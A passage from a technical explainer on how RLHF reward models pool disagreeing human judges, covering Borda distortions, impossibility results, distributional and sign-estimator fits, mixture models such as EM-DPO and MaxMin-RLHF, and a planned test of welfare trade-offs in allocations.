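A linear rule based on the sum and the minimum has the same problem. Fitted to the first three options, it gives the minimum a weight of exactly zero, even though some judges use maximin. If we replace (9, 1) with (10, 1), every pair still splits 60–40, so the fitted scores must still be equally spaced. The larger payoffs (10, 7 and 4) are equally spaced, but the sums (now 11, 9 and 8) are not. The best-fitting rule is therefore the sum minus the minimum, which for two people is the larger payoff, although every judge uses either the sum or the minimum.

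A single p fitted to pooled answers thus depends on the options as well as the judges, so an analyst who reports it as the population's inequality aversion should expect a different number from a different set of questions. Adding options doesn't change the percentages for separate pairs. On every pair where the two rules disagree, 60% of judges still choose the allocation with the larger total.

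### Overruling everybody

The model that cares about the larger payoff would choose (7.5, 1) over (7, 7), which no judge in the population would do. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, show that such failures can occur even when the unanimous preference is in the training data. They study linear reward models, where the score is a weighted sum of an option's features, and test them against two requirements from voting theory:

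- **Pareto optimality:** if every judge prefers a to b, the model must rank a above b.
- **Pairwise majority consistency:** if the model can produce a ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair, it must produce that ranking.

Ge and colleagues prove that fitting a linear model with the Bradley-Terry loss can violate both, even if every judge gives a complete ranking. Using another convex loss, such as the hinge loss, doesn't help.

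Their proof takes a small dataset and adds a nearly identical copy of each option. The large differences between the original options determine the weights. Everyone prefers one of the copies to its original, but the two are so similar that ranking them wrongly adds almost nothing to the loss.

For a similar case with allocations, suppose the options are (10, 1), (7, 2.02), (7.01, 2) and (4, 4). Every judge prefers (7, 2.02) to (7.01, 2), because both its sum and its minimum are higher. But the fitted weights are about 0.12 on the sum and −0.08 on the minimum, so the model ranks (7.01, 2) higher.

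Unrestricted scores avoid the Pareto failure but not the majority failure. If everyone prefers a to b, then a beats b and does at least as well as b against every other option, so a has the higher Borda score. But with the five options above, the pooled model ranks (4, 4) first, even though the sum rule's ranking agrees with the majority on every pair.

Ge and colleagues stress that their results are theoretical. Large language models have far more flexible features than the sum and the minimum, so experiments are needed to find out how often these failures occur in practice. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) describes a method for fitting linear reward models, tested on synthetic and real preference data, that violates the two requirements less often than the Bradley-Terry fit.

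### When the ranking matches average utility

Many developers would be content with a model that ranked options by their average utility to the judges. Siththaranjan and colleagues give a condition under which the pooled model does this. Each judge's utility for an option is the average over all judges plus a personal deviation. The deviations must be independent across options and have the same distribution for every option, with some chance that the deviations for two options nearly coincide. Of any two options, the one with the higher average then wins more than half of their direct comparisons and does at least as well as the other against every third option, so its Borda score is higher.

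This is plausible when the deviations are random mistakes, but not when judges follow different welfare rules. A judge who values (9, 1) unusually highly because of its total will probably also value (7, 2) highly, so the deviations aren't independent. They also differ in size between allocations. On the power-mean scale, the two kinds of judge value (9, 1) at 5 and 1, but both value (4, 4) at 4.

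If we treat these values as comparable between judges, the averages are 3.4 for (9, 1), 3.5 for (7, 2) and 4 for (4, 4), which reverses the pooled ranking. The sum-rule judges gain only 1 from (9, 1) instead of (4, 4), while the maximin judges lose 3.

Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the ranking can be wrong even when the majority favours the option with the higher average in every pair. In their example, 60% of people value a at 10 and the rest value it at 0. Option b is worth 3 to 90% of people and 1 to the others, and c is worth 2 to everyone. The average values of a, b and c are 6, 2.8 and 2. Option a beats each of the others 60% of the time, but b beats c 90% of the time, so b has the highest Borda score, 0.65 against 0.60 for a.

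An identity from the same paper explains what happens to strong preferences:

Borda score of a = average over judges j of Fⱼ(uⱼ(a))

Here uⱼ(a) is judge j's utility for a, and Fⱼ gives the share of options that judge j values less than a, counting ties as half. This version also compares each option with itself, which doesn't affect the ranking. Average utility has the same form but uses uⱼ(a) itself, so the pooled model replaces each judge's utility with a percentile.

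If a judge's utilities follow a bell curve, moving an option from average to one standard deviation above raises its percentile by 34 points, but moving it from two standard deviations above average to three raises it by only 2. Very high and very low utilities therefore usually count for too little. If the judge's utilities are instead spread evenly between the worst option and the best, the percentile is the utility rescaled to run from 0 to 1, so this distortion doesn't occur.

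Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the problem with a chatbot that advises American students on college admissions. Most users have high incomes and slightly prefer not to read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. The pooled model would learn to leave this information out, even though it may determine whether the low-income minority can afford to go.

### Why anonymous answers can't reveal average utility

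Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always recover the ranking by average utility from people's answers alone. In their example, option a is worth 0 to everyone. In one population, b is worth 3 to half the people and −1 to the other half, so its average is 1 and b is better. In a second population, b is worth 1 to half the people and −3 to the rest, so its average is −1 and a is better. If people make no mistakes, both populations split 50–50, so an algorithm given only these answers must produce the same ranking for both, and that ranking is wrong for at least one of them.

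One might hope that mistakes would help, since a Bradley-Terry judge with a strong preference answers more consistently than one with a weak preference. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang proved that average utility remains unrecoverable from anonymous answers in that case too. For example, 60% of the answers favour a over b in each of these populations:

| Population | Chance of picking a | Average score difference, a minus b |
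|---|---|---|
| Everyone alike | 60% | 0.41 |
| 80% of people | 74.9% | −0.23 for the whole population |
| The other 20% | 0.4% | |

In the second population, the minority opposes a so strongly that b has the higher average. The data can't distinguish a minority that strongly opposes a from a few more people who mildly prefer b.

Shirali and colleagues extend the result to any model in which the chance of choosing an option varies continuously with the score difference. One of their proofs takes any population, multiplies everybody's scores by, say, 100, and adds people who are indifferent between all the options until the original people make up only 1% of the total. The average scores stay the same, but 99% of the answers are now coin tosses. With a larger multiplier, the data come as close to pure coin tossing as we like while the correct ranking stays the same, so no fixed number of answers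 is enough to recover it.

This impossibility is consistent with the earlier results on recovering a mixture of welfare rules from anonymous choices. Those results assume that every judge applies a formula to known payoffs, while the impossibility applies when each judge may give each option any score, as is usual with chatbot responses.

### How much utility a pooled model can lose

Gölz and colleagues measure the damage by what they call distortion, the highest achievable average utility divided by the average utility that a method achieves, in the worst case. Each person's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and the person picks x over y with probability σ(s(u(x) − u(y))). A higher s means fewer mistakes. The bounds depend on the quantity

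K = (s/2) × (1 + e^(−s)) / (1 − e^(−s))

If someone would pick a worthless option over a perfect one 1% of the time, s is about 4.6 and K is about 2.34. When there are many options, no method that gets one answer per person can guarantee more than 1/K, or 43%, of the best possible average. Borda is proven to guarantee at least 1/K², or 18%, so its true worst case lies between 18% and 43%.

The 43% limit comes from the shape of the logistic curve, which is steepest where two options are almost equal. Suppose 2.3% of people value option a at 1 and every other option at 0, while the remaining people value a at 0 and every other option at 0.01. Each person in the minority cares a hundred times as much but affects the vote shares only about 43 times as much, so every comparison splits 50–50. Option a is worth 0.023 on average and each other option 0.0098, a ratio of 2.34, but the answers can't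 be used to tell a from the other options.

These guarantees assume that the developer chooses the best-scoring option. In practice, the trained model must stay close to its starting point, and Gölz and colleagues show that the loss can then grow exponentially with s. In their example, most comparisons involve an option c that the starting model almost never writes. Training can do little to make c more common, so it mainly changes how often the model writes a rather than b. Option a gives most people a small benefit, and b gives a tiny minority a large one. Nearly everyone prefers c to both, but the minority's votes for b over c outnumber the extra votes that a gets from the majority's mistakes. The model therefore writes b, although a has a much higher average utility.

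If the developer doesn't draw the options in each pair independently, there is no guarantee. Gölz and colleagues consider this a concern for Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks language models from users' pairwise votes, because the leaderboard shows new and highly ranked models more often.

### Surveys and simulated users

Shirali and colleagues give an example that is less extreme than the worst cases. Three equally common types of reader compare summaries of different lengths.

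| Reader | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes long summaries | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Likes short summaries | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Slightly prefers medium | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

The medium summary has the lowest average score but the highest Borda score. Shirali and colleagues call this "mediocrity promotion", though the Borda scores are close, at about 0.503 for medium and 0.498 for each of the others. If the readers' scores share a zero point, someone who cares about the worst-off reader might welcome the result, because the medium summary gives every reader 1 while each of the others gives two readers 0.

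Shirali and colleagues also tested how sensitive the Borda ranking is to the choice of options, using 1,519 questions from 19 Pew Research Center surveys. They divided respondents into Republicans, Democrats and people who lean towards neither party, estimated each group's scores from its answers, and calculated the ranking with every option equally common. They then searched for the smallest change in how often each option appears that would alter the ranking.

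In 306 questions (20%), the developer could alter the ranking by shifting probability from some options to others, and in 136 of these the top option could change. For half of the 306, a shift of less than 0.23 of the total probability would be enough. For example, in a question about buying an electric car, "not too likely" had the highest Borda score, although it was only the second or third choice of each group. "Not at all likely" had the highest average score. Shifting 0.2 of the probability changed the Borda winner.

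The other 80% of rankings stayed the same however often each option appeared, as long as none disappeared entirely. Borda scores and average scores also agreed on most questions, possibly because the groups often gave similar answers. The analysis may overstate how unstable rankings are in practice, because it searched for the most damaging change, which a developer might never make by accident. But it also treats everyone in a party as having the same scores, which hides within-party disagreements that could make other rankings unstable. Respondents chose one answer from a list rather than comparing pairs, so the pairwise results are estimates based on a logit model.

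In another test, Shirali and colleagues simulated users who preferred long, short or medium-length conversations and trained a reward model based on Llama-3-8B on their pooled answers. It agreed with the users' average score on 89.6% of test pairs. A language model trained with DPO on the same answers agreed on only 67.4%. Pooling distorted the reward model's ranking only slightly in this case, but preferences about length are much simpler than views about who should get what.

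To test what happens when judges apply different criteria, Siththaranjan and colleagues trained a reward model on pooled comparisons, some labelled for helpfulness and others for harmlessness, with no record of which. They tested it on 187 pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into producing harmful content. A model trained only on helpfulness scored the harmful response higher in 52% of pairs, and one trained only on harmlessness did so in 4%. The pooled model did so in 25%, a compromise that nobody had chosen as the right balance.

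### Is Borda a reasonable compromise?

One reasonable argument for Borda is that it doesn't let a 60% majority decide everything, because it also counts how far down the minority ranks the majority's favourite. Among the five allocations above, (9, 1) is the first choice of 60% of judges and the last choice of the other 40%, while nobody ranks (4, 4) lower than third. Many people would consider (4, 4) fairer. Using percentiles also limits the influence of people with extreme preferences, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to such people could be dangerous.

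Borda, whose points fall by equal steps from one place to the next, can also be calculated from pairwise percentages alone. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no other rule that awards points for each place in a judge's ranking has this property. Suppose one judge ranks three options b, a, c and another ranks them c, a, b. Every pair splits 50–50, as it would if the rankings were a, b, c and c, b, a. Option a gets two second places in the first case, and a first and a last place in the second. A rule calculated from the percentages must give it the same total in both cases, and only equal steps do that.

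The compromise depends on which allocations are listed, which weakens this defence. With only the first three, Borda chooses (9, 1), the option that 40% of judges like least. Borda is also well known for rewarding tactical voting. With all five listed, the sum-rule judges could get their preferred allocation chosen by pretending to prefer (3, 3) and (2.5, 2.5) to (4, 4), which would cut the score of (4, 4) from 0.70 to 0.40.

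The pooled ranking still depends on the list of allocations when the developer draws them at random instead of picking them by hand. Suppose a computer draws each recipient's payoff at random between 0 and 10. With the same two kinds of judge, the pooled model ranks (4, 4) above (9, 1) unless more than 71% of judges follow the sum rule. If the payoffs range from 0 to 20, the threshold rises to 85%. Both lists look neutral, but a population with 80% sum-rule judges would appear efficiency-minded on the first and equality-minded on the second.

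Borda is easier to defend when the list consists of the real alternatives. If a council must adopt one of five budgets, it makes some sense to ask how each compares with the other four, although a budget that nobody wants can still affect the result. When the list instead consists of responses sampled from a language model, the mix depends on the prompt, the sampling settings and the model version, and none of these is a reason to care more or less about the worst-off person.

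## Collecting and fitting data so that disagreement survives

A pooled model's ranking depends on which options the developer lists, and its scores don't show who disagreed with whom. A developer can reduce these problems by fitting the answers differently or by recording more about them. The table orders the remedies by how much the developer has to record.

| What the developer records | What it can recover | Main assumption |
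|---|---|---|
| One anonymous answer per judge | A spread of scores for each option | A judge's scores for different options are unrelated |
| The same | The order of the options by average score | Disagreement is symmetric |
| The same, with response times | The average score difference | All judges need equally strong evidence before they answer |
| Two linked answers per judge | A better estimate of the average | Disagreement is moderate and not lopsided |
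| An answer from every type of judge | The average score difference | The developer knows the types |
| Many answers per judge, or three-way choices | The types and each type's scores | A few types describe everybody |

None of these methods recovers a welfare rule directly. Recovering one requires the scores to be a function of known payoffs, such as a power mean.

### One anonymous answer per judge

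One option is to give each response a range of scores instead of a single score. Siththaranjan and colleagues call this distributional preference learning and propose two versions. In the mean-and-variance version, the model gives option a a mean score μ(a) and a standard deviation s(a). If a judge picks a over b, the loss is

−log Φ((μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(s(a)² + s(b)²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The value of Φ is the probability that a random draw from a's scores is higher than one from b's. With means of 2 and 1, this probability is 76% if both standard deviations are 1, but only 59% if both are 3.

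The categorical version uses a fixed list of evenly spaced scores u₁, …, uₙ, and the model gives each option a probability q for each score. The loss is

−log (sum over i and j of q(uᵢ | a) × q(uⱼ | b) × w)

where w is 1 if uᵢ is higher than uⱼ, ½ if they are equal and 0 otherwise. This version can represent an option that half the judges love and half hate.

r² is the share of the variance in scores that the options explain. It equals the variance of the options' mean scores divided by the sum of that variance and the average variance within options. A low r² suggests that something the developer didn't record affected the answers. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on comparisons that annotators had judged for either helpfulness or harmlessness.

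| Training data | r², mean-and-variance | r², categorical |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both, without labels | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Both versions of r² are lowest for the combined data, so both reflect the conflict between the two criteria. But they give very different values for the same data, so r² is useful only for comparing datasets, with the same version used for each. It also doesn't separate disagreement from carelessness, since both widen the spread.

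Developers can use the spread to avoid controversial responses. In the jailbreak test described earlier, the ordinary pooled model scored the harmful response higher in 25% of pairs. Scoring each response by the first percentile of its distribution reduced this to 20% with the mean-and-variance version and 13% with the categorical one. Accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons was about 2 percentage points lower than the pooled model's.

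For allocations, though, the method can attribute the spread to the wrong option. Suppose again that 60% of judges follow the sum rule and 40% follow maximin, so every pair among (9, 1), (7, 2) and (4, 4) splits 60–40. On the power-mean scale, judges value (9, 1) at either 5 or 1, but they all value (4, 4) at 4. The mean-and-variance model can match the three splits as closely as we like by giving nearly all the spread to (9, 1), but it can match them equally well by giving nearly all of it to (4, 4), the only allocation whose value the judges agree on. This happens because the model treats a judge's scores for different options as independent, which they aren't when judges follow different welfare rules.

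In *The Sign Estimator*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias keep a single score per option but replace the usual loss with a count of the answers that the scores predict wrongly. Every wrong prediction counts equally, however far apart the scores are, so the best scores match the majority on every pair if any set of scores can do so. In practice, they replace the count with a smooth curve that becomes steeper during training. They warn against the convex losses usually used in place of such a count, because these would bring back the problems of the standard fit.

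The majority ranks options in the order of their average scores if disagreement is symmetric. If a and b have the same average score, and for every judge who prefers a by some amount another prefers b by the same amount, the votes split evenly. If everybody's score for a then rises slightly, a wins more than half the votes, so a majority for a means that a has the higher average. The normal distributions that economists often use for differences between people are symmetric in this way.

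An early version of the paper assumes only that the scores for each option are symmetric, but the proof also requires the differences between two options' scores to be symmetric. Suppose three judges' scores for option a differ from the average by −1, 0 and 1, and their scores for option b by 0, 1 and −1. Each set is symmetric, but the differences between them are −1, −1 and 2, which are not.

The method is consistent with the proofs that anonymous answers can't reveal average utility, because those proofs use populations that the method excludes. In the two populations that Siththaranjan and colleagues compare, disagreement about b is symmetric but nobody makes mistakes, so both split 50–50. With logistic noise, 61% would pick b in the population where b's average utility is 1, and 39% would pick it where the average is −1, so the majority would be right in both. In the earlier example where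 20% of people strongly oppose a, people do make mistakes, but the disagreement is asymmetric.

Aouad and colleagues tested the sign estimator on 200 simulated people. They gave a language model summaries of real people's survey answers and asked how likely each person was to prefer one chatbot response to another, for 43,834 pairs. The standard fit disagreed with the average utility on about 12% of pairs, and the sign estimator on about 8%. The simulated people didn't satisfy the symmetry assumption, so the estimator can help even when that assumption fails. *The Sign Estimator*, in the version published in 2026 at ICML, a machine learning conference, reports that the estimator also predicted preferences more accurately than the standard method on real human feedback.

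The improvement has two drawbacks. The method recovers only the order of the options, not how much better one is than another. Its error also shrinks only with the cube root of the number of comparisons, so halving the error takes about eight times as much data, compared with four times for ordinary estimates.

Whether disagreement is symmetric depends on the subject. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* checked a similar assumption on 68,448 valuations from economic experiments and found that it failed: the median deviation from the average was $2.77 instead of zero. Symmetry also fails for the mix of sum-rule and maximin judges. For that mix, the sign estimator ranks (9, 1) above (4, 4) whatever other allocations the developer lists, which removes the erratic behaviour of Borda scores. But it adopts the majority's rule, even though (4, 4) has the higher average on the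 power-mean scale.

Recording response times can remove the need for symmetry. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) uses the drift-diffusion model from psychology, in which a judge gathers noisy evidence about two options and answers when the evidence for either one reaches a threshold. Stronger preferences produce faster answers. In the lopsided example above, the strongly opposed minority would answer about two and a half times as fast as the majority, which would reveal how strongly the minority feels.

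Echenique and colleagues weight each answer by a function of its response time, chosen so that the weighted answers average out to the mean score difference however judges' preferences vary. They prove that this works with one anonymous answer per judge if all judges share a threshold, even if the developer doesn't know it. Assuming a shared threshold amounts to assuming equal noise, so it doesn't settle whether different people's scores have a common unit. Reading speed is another difficulty, especially with long chatbot responses, though it should matter less with short lists of payoffs.

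### Two answers from the same judge

The standard fit treats the share of judges who pick a as if it were the choice probability of one average judge. The two differ because the logistic curve bends. Shirali and colleagues add the next term of a Taylor expansion:

share choosing a ≈ σ(m) + ½ σ″(m) × V

Here m is the average score difference, V is its variance across judges, and σ″ measures how the logistic curve bends.

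Shirali and colleagues prove that the usual kinds of estimator can't recover V from anonymous answers, but linking each judge's answers lets a developer approximate it. As shown earlier, repeating a question reveals the variance of judges' choice probabilities. Dividing this variance by the squared slope of the logistic curve gives an estimate of V. The developer can avoid repeating every question by training a second model to predict the chance that the same judge makes any two given choices.

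The next table applies the correction to two populations with unlimited data. The equation can have several solutions, so the table shows the one closest to zero.

| Population | True average difference, a minus b | Standard fit | Corrected fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half score a 1.5 higher, half score b 0.5 higher | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 80% score a 1.09 higher, 20% score b 5.5 higher | −0.23 | 0.41 | 0.69 |

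The correction works well for the first population but worsens the estimate for the second, the lopsided example from earlier. It accounts for how much judges disagree, but not for a small group that feels much more strongly than the rest.

Shirali and colleagues tested a corrected version of DPO in a simulation with three types of user. Ordinary DPO favoured responses in the middle, although the best policy favoured those on either side. The corrected version favoured the same responses as the best policy, and it came even closer to that policy when the correction was stronger than the theory recommends.

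### An answer from every type

A developer who knows the types and can ask each one about every pair can recover the average score difference exactly with unlimited data. Suppose three types score option a higher than option b by 2, 1 and −1.5. All three pick option a in 11.7% of cases and option b in 2.6%. The ratio is 4.48, and its natural logarithm is 1.5, the sum of the three differences. Dividing by three gives the average, 0.5.

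This works because Bradley-Terry odds multiply when judges answer independently. Shirali and colleagues turn it into a loss that uses only the unanimous answers and multiplies the model's score difference by the number of types. In the example, this discards about 86% of the comparisons.

Shirali and colleagues prove that discarding so much data is unavoidable for methods like DPO that train the language model directly on comparisons. If there are more than three types, any loss of this kind that leads to the best policy must ignore every comparison on which the types disagree. How often two particular types outvote the others depends on each type's own scores, whereas the policy encodes only the average. The alternative is to fit a separate reward model for each type and average their scores, which uses all the answers but takes more compute and storage.

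In their test with simulated preferences about length, the unanimous answers raised agreement with the average score from 89.6% to 93.9% for the reward model and from 67.4% to 71.7% for the language model trained with DPO. But the researchers simulated answers to each pair repeatedly until all three types agreed, so they never had to drop a pair. With real judges, the same method would require many more answers or leave a much smaller dataset.

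### Finding the types

Developers rarely know the types in advance. With many answers per judge, or with choices among three options, they can try to infer them. (Pairs alone can hide types if each judge answers only once.) EM-DPO, the algorithm of Chidambaram and colleagues, starts with a chosen number of copies of the language model, one for each type, and a guess at how common the types are. It then alternates between two steps:

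1. **Assign the judges.** For each judge, calculate the probability of belonging to each type, given the judge's answers and the current models.
2. **Retrain the models.** Update each type's share of the population to the average of these probabilities. Then train each type's model on all the answers, weighting every answer by the probability that its judge belongs to that type.

If a judge has a 94% probability of belonging to one type and 6% of belonging to another, their answers get weights of 0.94 and 0.06 when fitting the two types' models. *MaxMin-RLHF* uses a simpler version that assigns each judge entirely to the best-fitting type. This is harmless when each judge's type is obvious, but when judges have given few answers, it treats uncertain assignments as certain.

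Chidambaram and colleagues tested EM-DPO on users simulated from opinion polls in Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan, with 32 questions per user. On average, the best model for each country predicted users' choices correctly 73.5% of the time, compared with 73.0% for a single DPO model. Accuracy rose by 3 percentage points for Britain, the smallest group, and fell slightly for Indonesia and Mexico. The separate models expressed stronger preferences in the right direction, but this test gives weaker support for finding user types than the earlier test with opposed personalities.

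Adding types can also make the estimates worse. Aouad and colleagues ran the *MaxMin-RLHF* algorithm on their simulated people, with five answers per judge. Two types gave a better estimate of average utility than one, but the results got worse with three or five. The sign estimator did better than all of these versions without using judges' identities.

Allocations are an easier case because each type needs only a few parameters, such as p and a noise scale, instead of a whole language model. The same two steps fit a mixture of welfare rules. The mixture describes how each type of judge trades one recipient's payoff against another's, but it doesn't settle how to decide when the types disagree.

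### Rules that the designer chooses

Several methods answer that last question by applying a welfare rule to the judges. The designer chooses this rule in advance, so the data provide no evidence that anyone supports it.

*MaxMin-RLHF* finds the type of user that the current language model serves worst, trains the model to raise that type's score, and repeats. It does this because a single reward model can predict minorities' preferences poorly. With two equally large groups of simulated users, a single model correctly predicted the first group's choices 67% of the time and the second group's 70% of the time. When the first group was ten times as large as the second, the figures were 72% and 42%.

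The benefits of maximin training itself are less clear. For one pair of groups, the maximin model's responses beat the starting model's 57.5% and 60% of the time when GPT-4 judged them by each group's preferences. A single-reward model, also trained on equally large groups, got 56% and 52%. Another single-reward model got 55% and 45%, but it is a less fair comparison because it was trained on ten times as many users from the first group as from the second. The gains over the single-reward model trained on equal groups were also small for the other two pairs, and each test used only 50 prompts.

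Chidambaram and colleagues instead minimise the largest regret across types. A type's regret is the score it would get from its own ideal policy minus the score it gets from the shared one. Adding a constant to all of a type's scores changes both terms equally, so this method avoids the zero-point problem that affects maximin. In their tests, the largest regret was 1.73 on the polling data and 3.44 on the personality data, compared with 3.18 and 4.14 for a single DPO model.

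Regret still requires a common unit, and adding an option that isn't chosen can change the result. Suppose one person scores a and b at 2 and 0, and another scores them at 0 and 1. The largest regret is 1 under a and 2 under b, so the method picks a. Now add an option c, which the first person scores at −5 and the second at 4. The second person's best score rises to 4, and the largest regrets become 4 under a, 3 under b and 7 under c. The method switches to b, although neither person's scores for a and b have changed.

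Other methods let the designer choose from a family of rules. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (2024) uses a parameter that moves the rule from the sum to leximin, a version of maximin that breaks ties by comparing the next worst-off person. Zhong and colleagues also offer a choice of rules. To guard against estimation error, they judge each policy by the least favourable scores consistent with the data.

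*Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues, 2022) suggests that the choice of welfare rule may make little practical difference. In the experiment, small groups of people in Britain gave their opinions on political questions, such as whether to lower speed limits. A language model with 70 billion parameters wrote 16 candidate consensus statements for each group. A reward model predicted how much each member would agree with each statement, and a welfare rule combined the predictions to select one.

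The researchers used members' actual ratings on a seven-point scale to compare statements selected by the sum, the Nash product and the minimum. No rule's selections scored best by that rule, although each would have if the choice of rule had mattered as intended. The only difference that chance couldn't easily explain was that statements selected by the sum had higher minimum ratings than those selected by the minimum, the opposite of the intended effect.

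Bakker and colleagues suggest that the three rules mostly favoured the same statements, since even the statements chosen by the sum pleased the least satisfied members. The reward model's training may also have contributed to the null result. They trained it on pairs of statements rated by the same person, so the minimum was subject to the zero-point problem, although they assumed for simplicity that the scores were comparable. The result therefore shows only that changing the rule in the software doesn't guarantee a different outcome for people, not that welfare rules are interchangeable.

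The best argument for choosing a rule explicitly is that developers can't avoid choosing one. Zhong and colleagues point out that pooling also settles conflicts between people, but without making the rule explicit. An explicit rule can be criticised, defended and changed. Shirali and colleagues object that maximin and the Nash product have no definite meaning when the scores come only from comparisons. These positions are compatible. A developer can choose a rule openly, but must then either collect scores to which the rule applies or state the assumed zero point and unit.

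Shirali and colleagues call the choice a social and policy question and accept that policymakers may want to give disadvantaged people more weight. People may change their answers once they know the rule. Zhong and colleagues cite work showing that methods like theirs can reward dishonest answers. Under maximin, for instance, a group might gain by appearing harder to satisfy than it is.

### A plan for comparisons of allocations

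Suppose a developer wants a model to advise a relief fund on dividing cash among households after a flood. The households have similar incomes and losses, and payoffs are in hundreds of dollars. The developer recruits 600 adults from the general population who have no stake in the outcome, tells them the fund will carry out some of their choices, and asks each one 24 questions.

| Questions per judge | Form | Purpose |
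|---|---|---|
| 8 | Unequal or equal split between two households, with cut-offs from p = −5 to p = 1 | Estimate p and the noise |
| 6 | Pairs for three households that vary the total, minimum and spread separately | Check whether a power mean fits, or whether judges penalise gaps |
| 4 | Choices among three allocations | Help reveal opposed types |
| 4 | Repeats, two of them with all payoffs multiplied by ten | Separate disagreement from inconsistency, and check whether the stakes matter |
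| 2 | One allocation gives every household more | Estimate careless mistakes |

The developer draws the questions at random from a larger bank, so the questions a judge sees don't depend on the judge's views. Each record contains a code for the judge, the payoffs in every option, the order of the options on the screen, the choice and the response time. Judges can say they are undecided. With 600 judges, a type that makes up a tenth of the population would have about 60 members in the sample, which is enough to detect the type if its choices are distinctive.

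The developer first uses the repeated and obvious questions to check how reliable the answers are. The developer then fits p and the noise scale for all judges together, in a model that pulls uncertain individual estimates towards the population average. The next step is to fit mixtures with two, three and four types of judge, adding a type only if it improves predictions for judges left out of the fit. Comparing the results with a pooled Bradley-Terry model of the same answers would show how much pooling distorts the ranking.

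Suppose we find that 60% of judges have p close to 0.8 and 40% have p close to −3. The fund must choose among three plans for two households. For each type of judge, the table shows the equal payment per household that would be as good as each plan.

| Plan | p = 0.8 (60%) | p = −3 (40%) | Average over judges | Lower of the two | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (9, 1) | 4.62 | 1.26 | 3.27 | 1.26 | 2.74 |
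| (6, 3) | 4.45 | 3.63 | 4.12 | 3.63 | 0.37 |
| (4, 4) | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 0.62 |

A majority vote selects (9, 1). Averaging selects (6, 3), as does minimizing the largest regret, and maximin across the types selects (4, 4). Collecting more answers would make the estimates of the types and their shares more precise, but it wouldn't settle which of these methods the fund should use.

The values in the table are amounts of money per household, so unlike reward scores, they have a natural unit and zero point. Averaging them still involves a judgement about how to compare judges, because they measure how good each type of judge thinks a plan is for the households, not how much the judges care about the decision. A fund that doesn't want to make that comparison can use the majority vote, which needs no common unit but gives the 40% no influence here.

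Once the fund has chosen a method, the developer can use it to score new allocations and generate training comparisons from those scores. The developer should also keep the original answers with their judge codes, so the fund can change the method later without asking everyone again.

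## Testing whether a trained model holds the trade-off

After the developer trains a reward model on comparisons collected with the relief fund's chosen method, the model may predict nearly all the held-out answers and still have learned the wrong trade-off, because many pairs have the same answer under every plausible rule. It may also give higher scores to round numbers or to a certain style of writing. To test the model, the developer can treat it as one more judge, have it score allocations that the rules rank differently, and fit a welfare rule to the scores.

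### Simulated judges with known rules

The developer should first check that the test works when they already know the right answer. They simulate 600 judges who answer the fund's 24 questions according to a chosen rule, with a realistic amount of noise. They then train a new reward model on these answers, using the same starting model, wording and settings as for the real one, and run the whole test on it. Five simulated populations cover the main ways in which the test could mislead:

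- Everyone has p = 0.8.
- Everyone has p = −3.
- Everyone maximises the sum minus a penalty for gaps.
- 60% have p = 0.8 and 40% have p = −3.
- Everyone tosses a coin.

Judges in the first population consider (9, 1) as good as 4.62 each, and judges in the second consider it as good as 1.26 each. If the two reward models imply similar amounts, such as about 3 each, either they didn't learn the rules from this many answers or the test can't detect what they learned. A result of 3 for the real judges would then not show how they trade equity against efficiency.

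The third population shows whether the test detects that the power mean is the wrong family. In the fourth, no single p is right, so a test that reports a precise p and no failures isn't sensitive enough. In the fifth, any trade-off that appears must come from something other than the judges, most likely the starting model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) gives a reason to check the starting model. It derives implicit reward scores by comparing Llama 3.2 with Gemma 2 on the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" "Freedom" falls at the Llama end of the scale and "Love" at the Gemma end. Training two different starting models on the real answers would show whether the trade-off also depends on the starting model.

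### Tests of the real reward model

The thresholds below are suggestions. The developer should set them before seeing any results.

| Test | What counts as failure |
|---|---|
| Recover the simulated judges' rules | The equal split that matches an unequal allocation is off by more than 10% on average |
| Score held-out allocations | The score falls in more than 2% of cases when everyone gets more, or the ranking depends on which recipient comes first |
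| Fit p and the linear family | Neither predicts the matching equal splits to within 10%, or the fitted rule lies outside the judges' margin of error |
| Choose from budgets | The choices are less consistent than the median judge's |
| Reword the scenarios | The matching equal splits move by more than 10% when the judges' answers don't change |
| Change the recipients and stakes | The model's choice switches where the judges' choices don't, or the reverse |
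| Compare with all the judges | The predicted shares are clearly less accurate than one half of the judges would be as a guide to the other half |

The developer writes each allocation in the same form as the training data, for example "Household A receives $900 and household B receives $100". The held-out allocations should include some amounts larger than any in the training data. Reward scores have no unit, so the developer scores equal splits of increasing size until one gets the same score as the unequal allocation. This method uses only the order of the scores, so it works even if the score is a curved function of the power mean.

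| Allocation | Matching equal split if p = ½ | If the rule is the sum minus ¼ of the gap | If the rule is the Nash product |
|---|---|---|---|
| (9, 1) | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| (36, 4) | 16 | 16 | 12 |
| (25, 1) | 9 | 10 | 5 |
| (81, 1) | 25 | 31 | 9 |

The first two rows can't distinguish p = ½ from the linear rule, but the last row can. The developer should also include some of the three-recipient pairs described earlier.

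For the budget test, the developer lists about 30 points on each of 50 budget lines and records which point on each line scores highest. If the prompt is always the same, a single fixed function ranks all the allocations, so apart from rounding, contradictions can arise only if the model sometimes gives a lower score when everyone gets more. The test is more informative if the prompt includes the budget and the prices, as a real request would, because these can then affect the scores.

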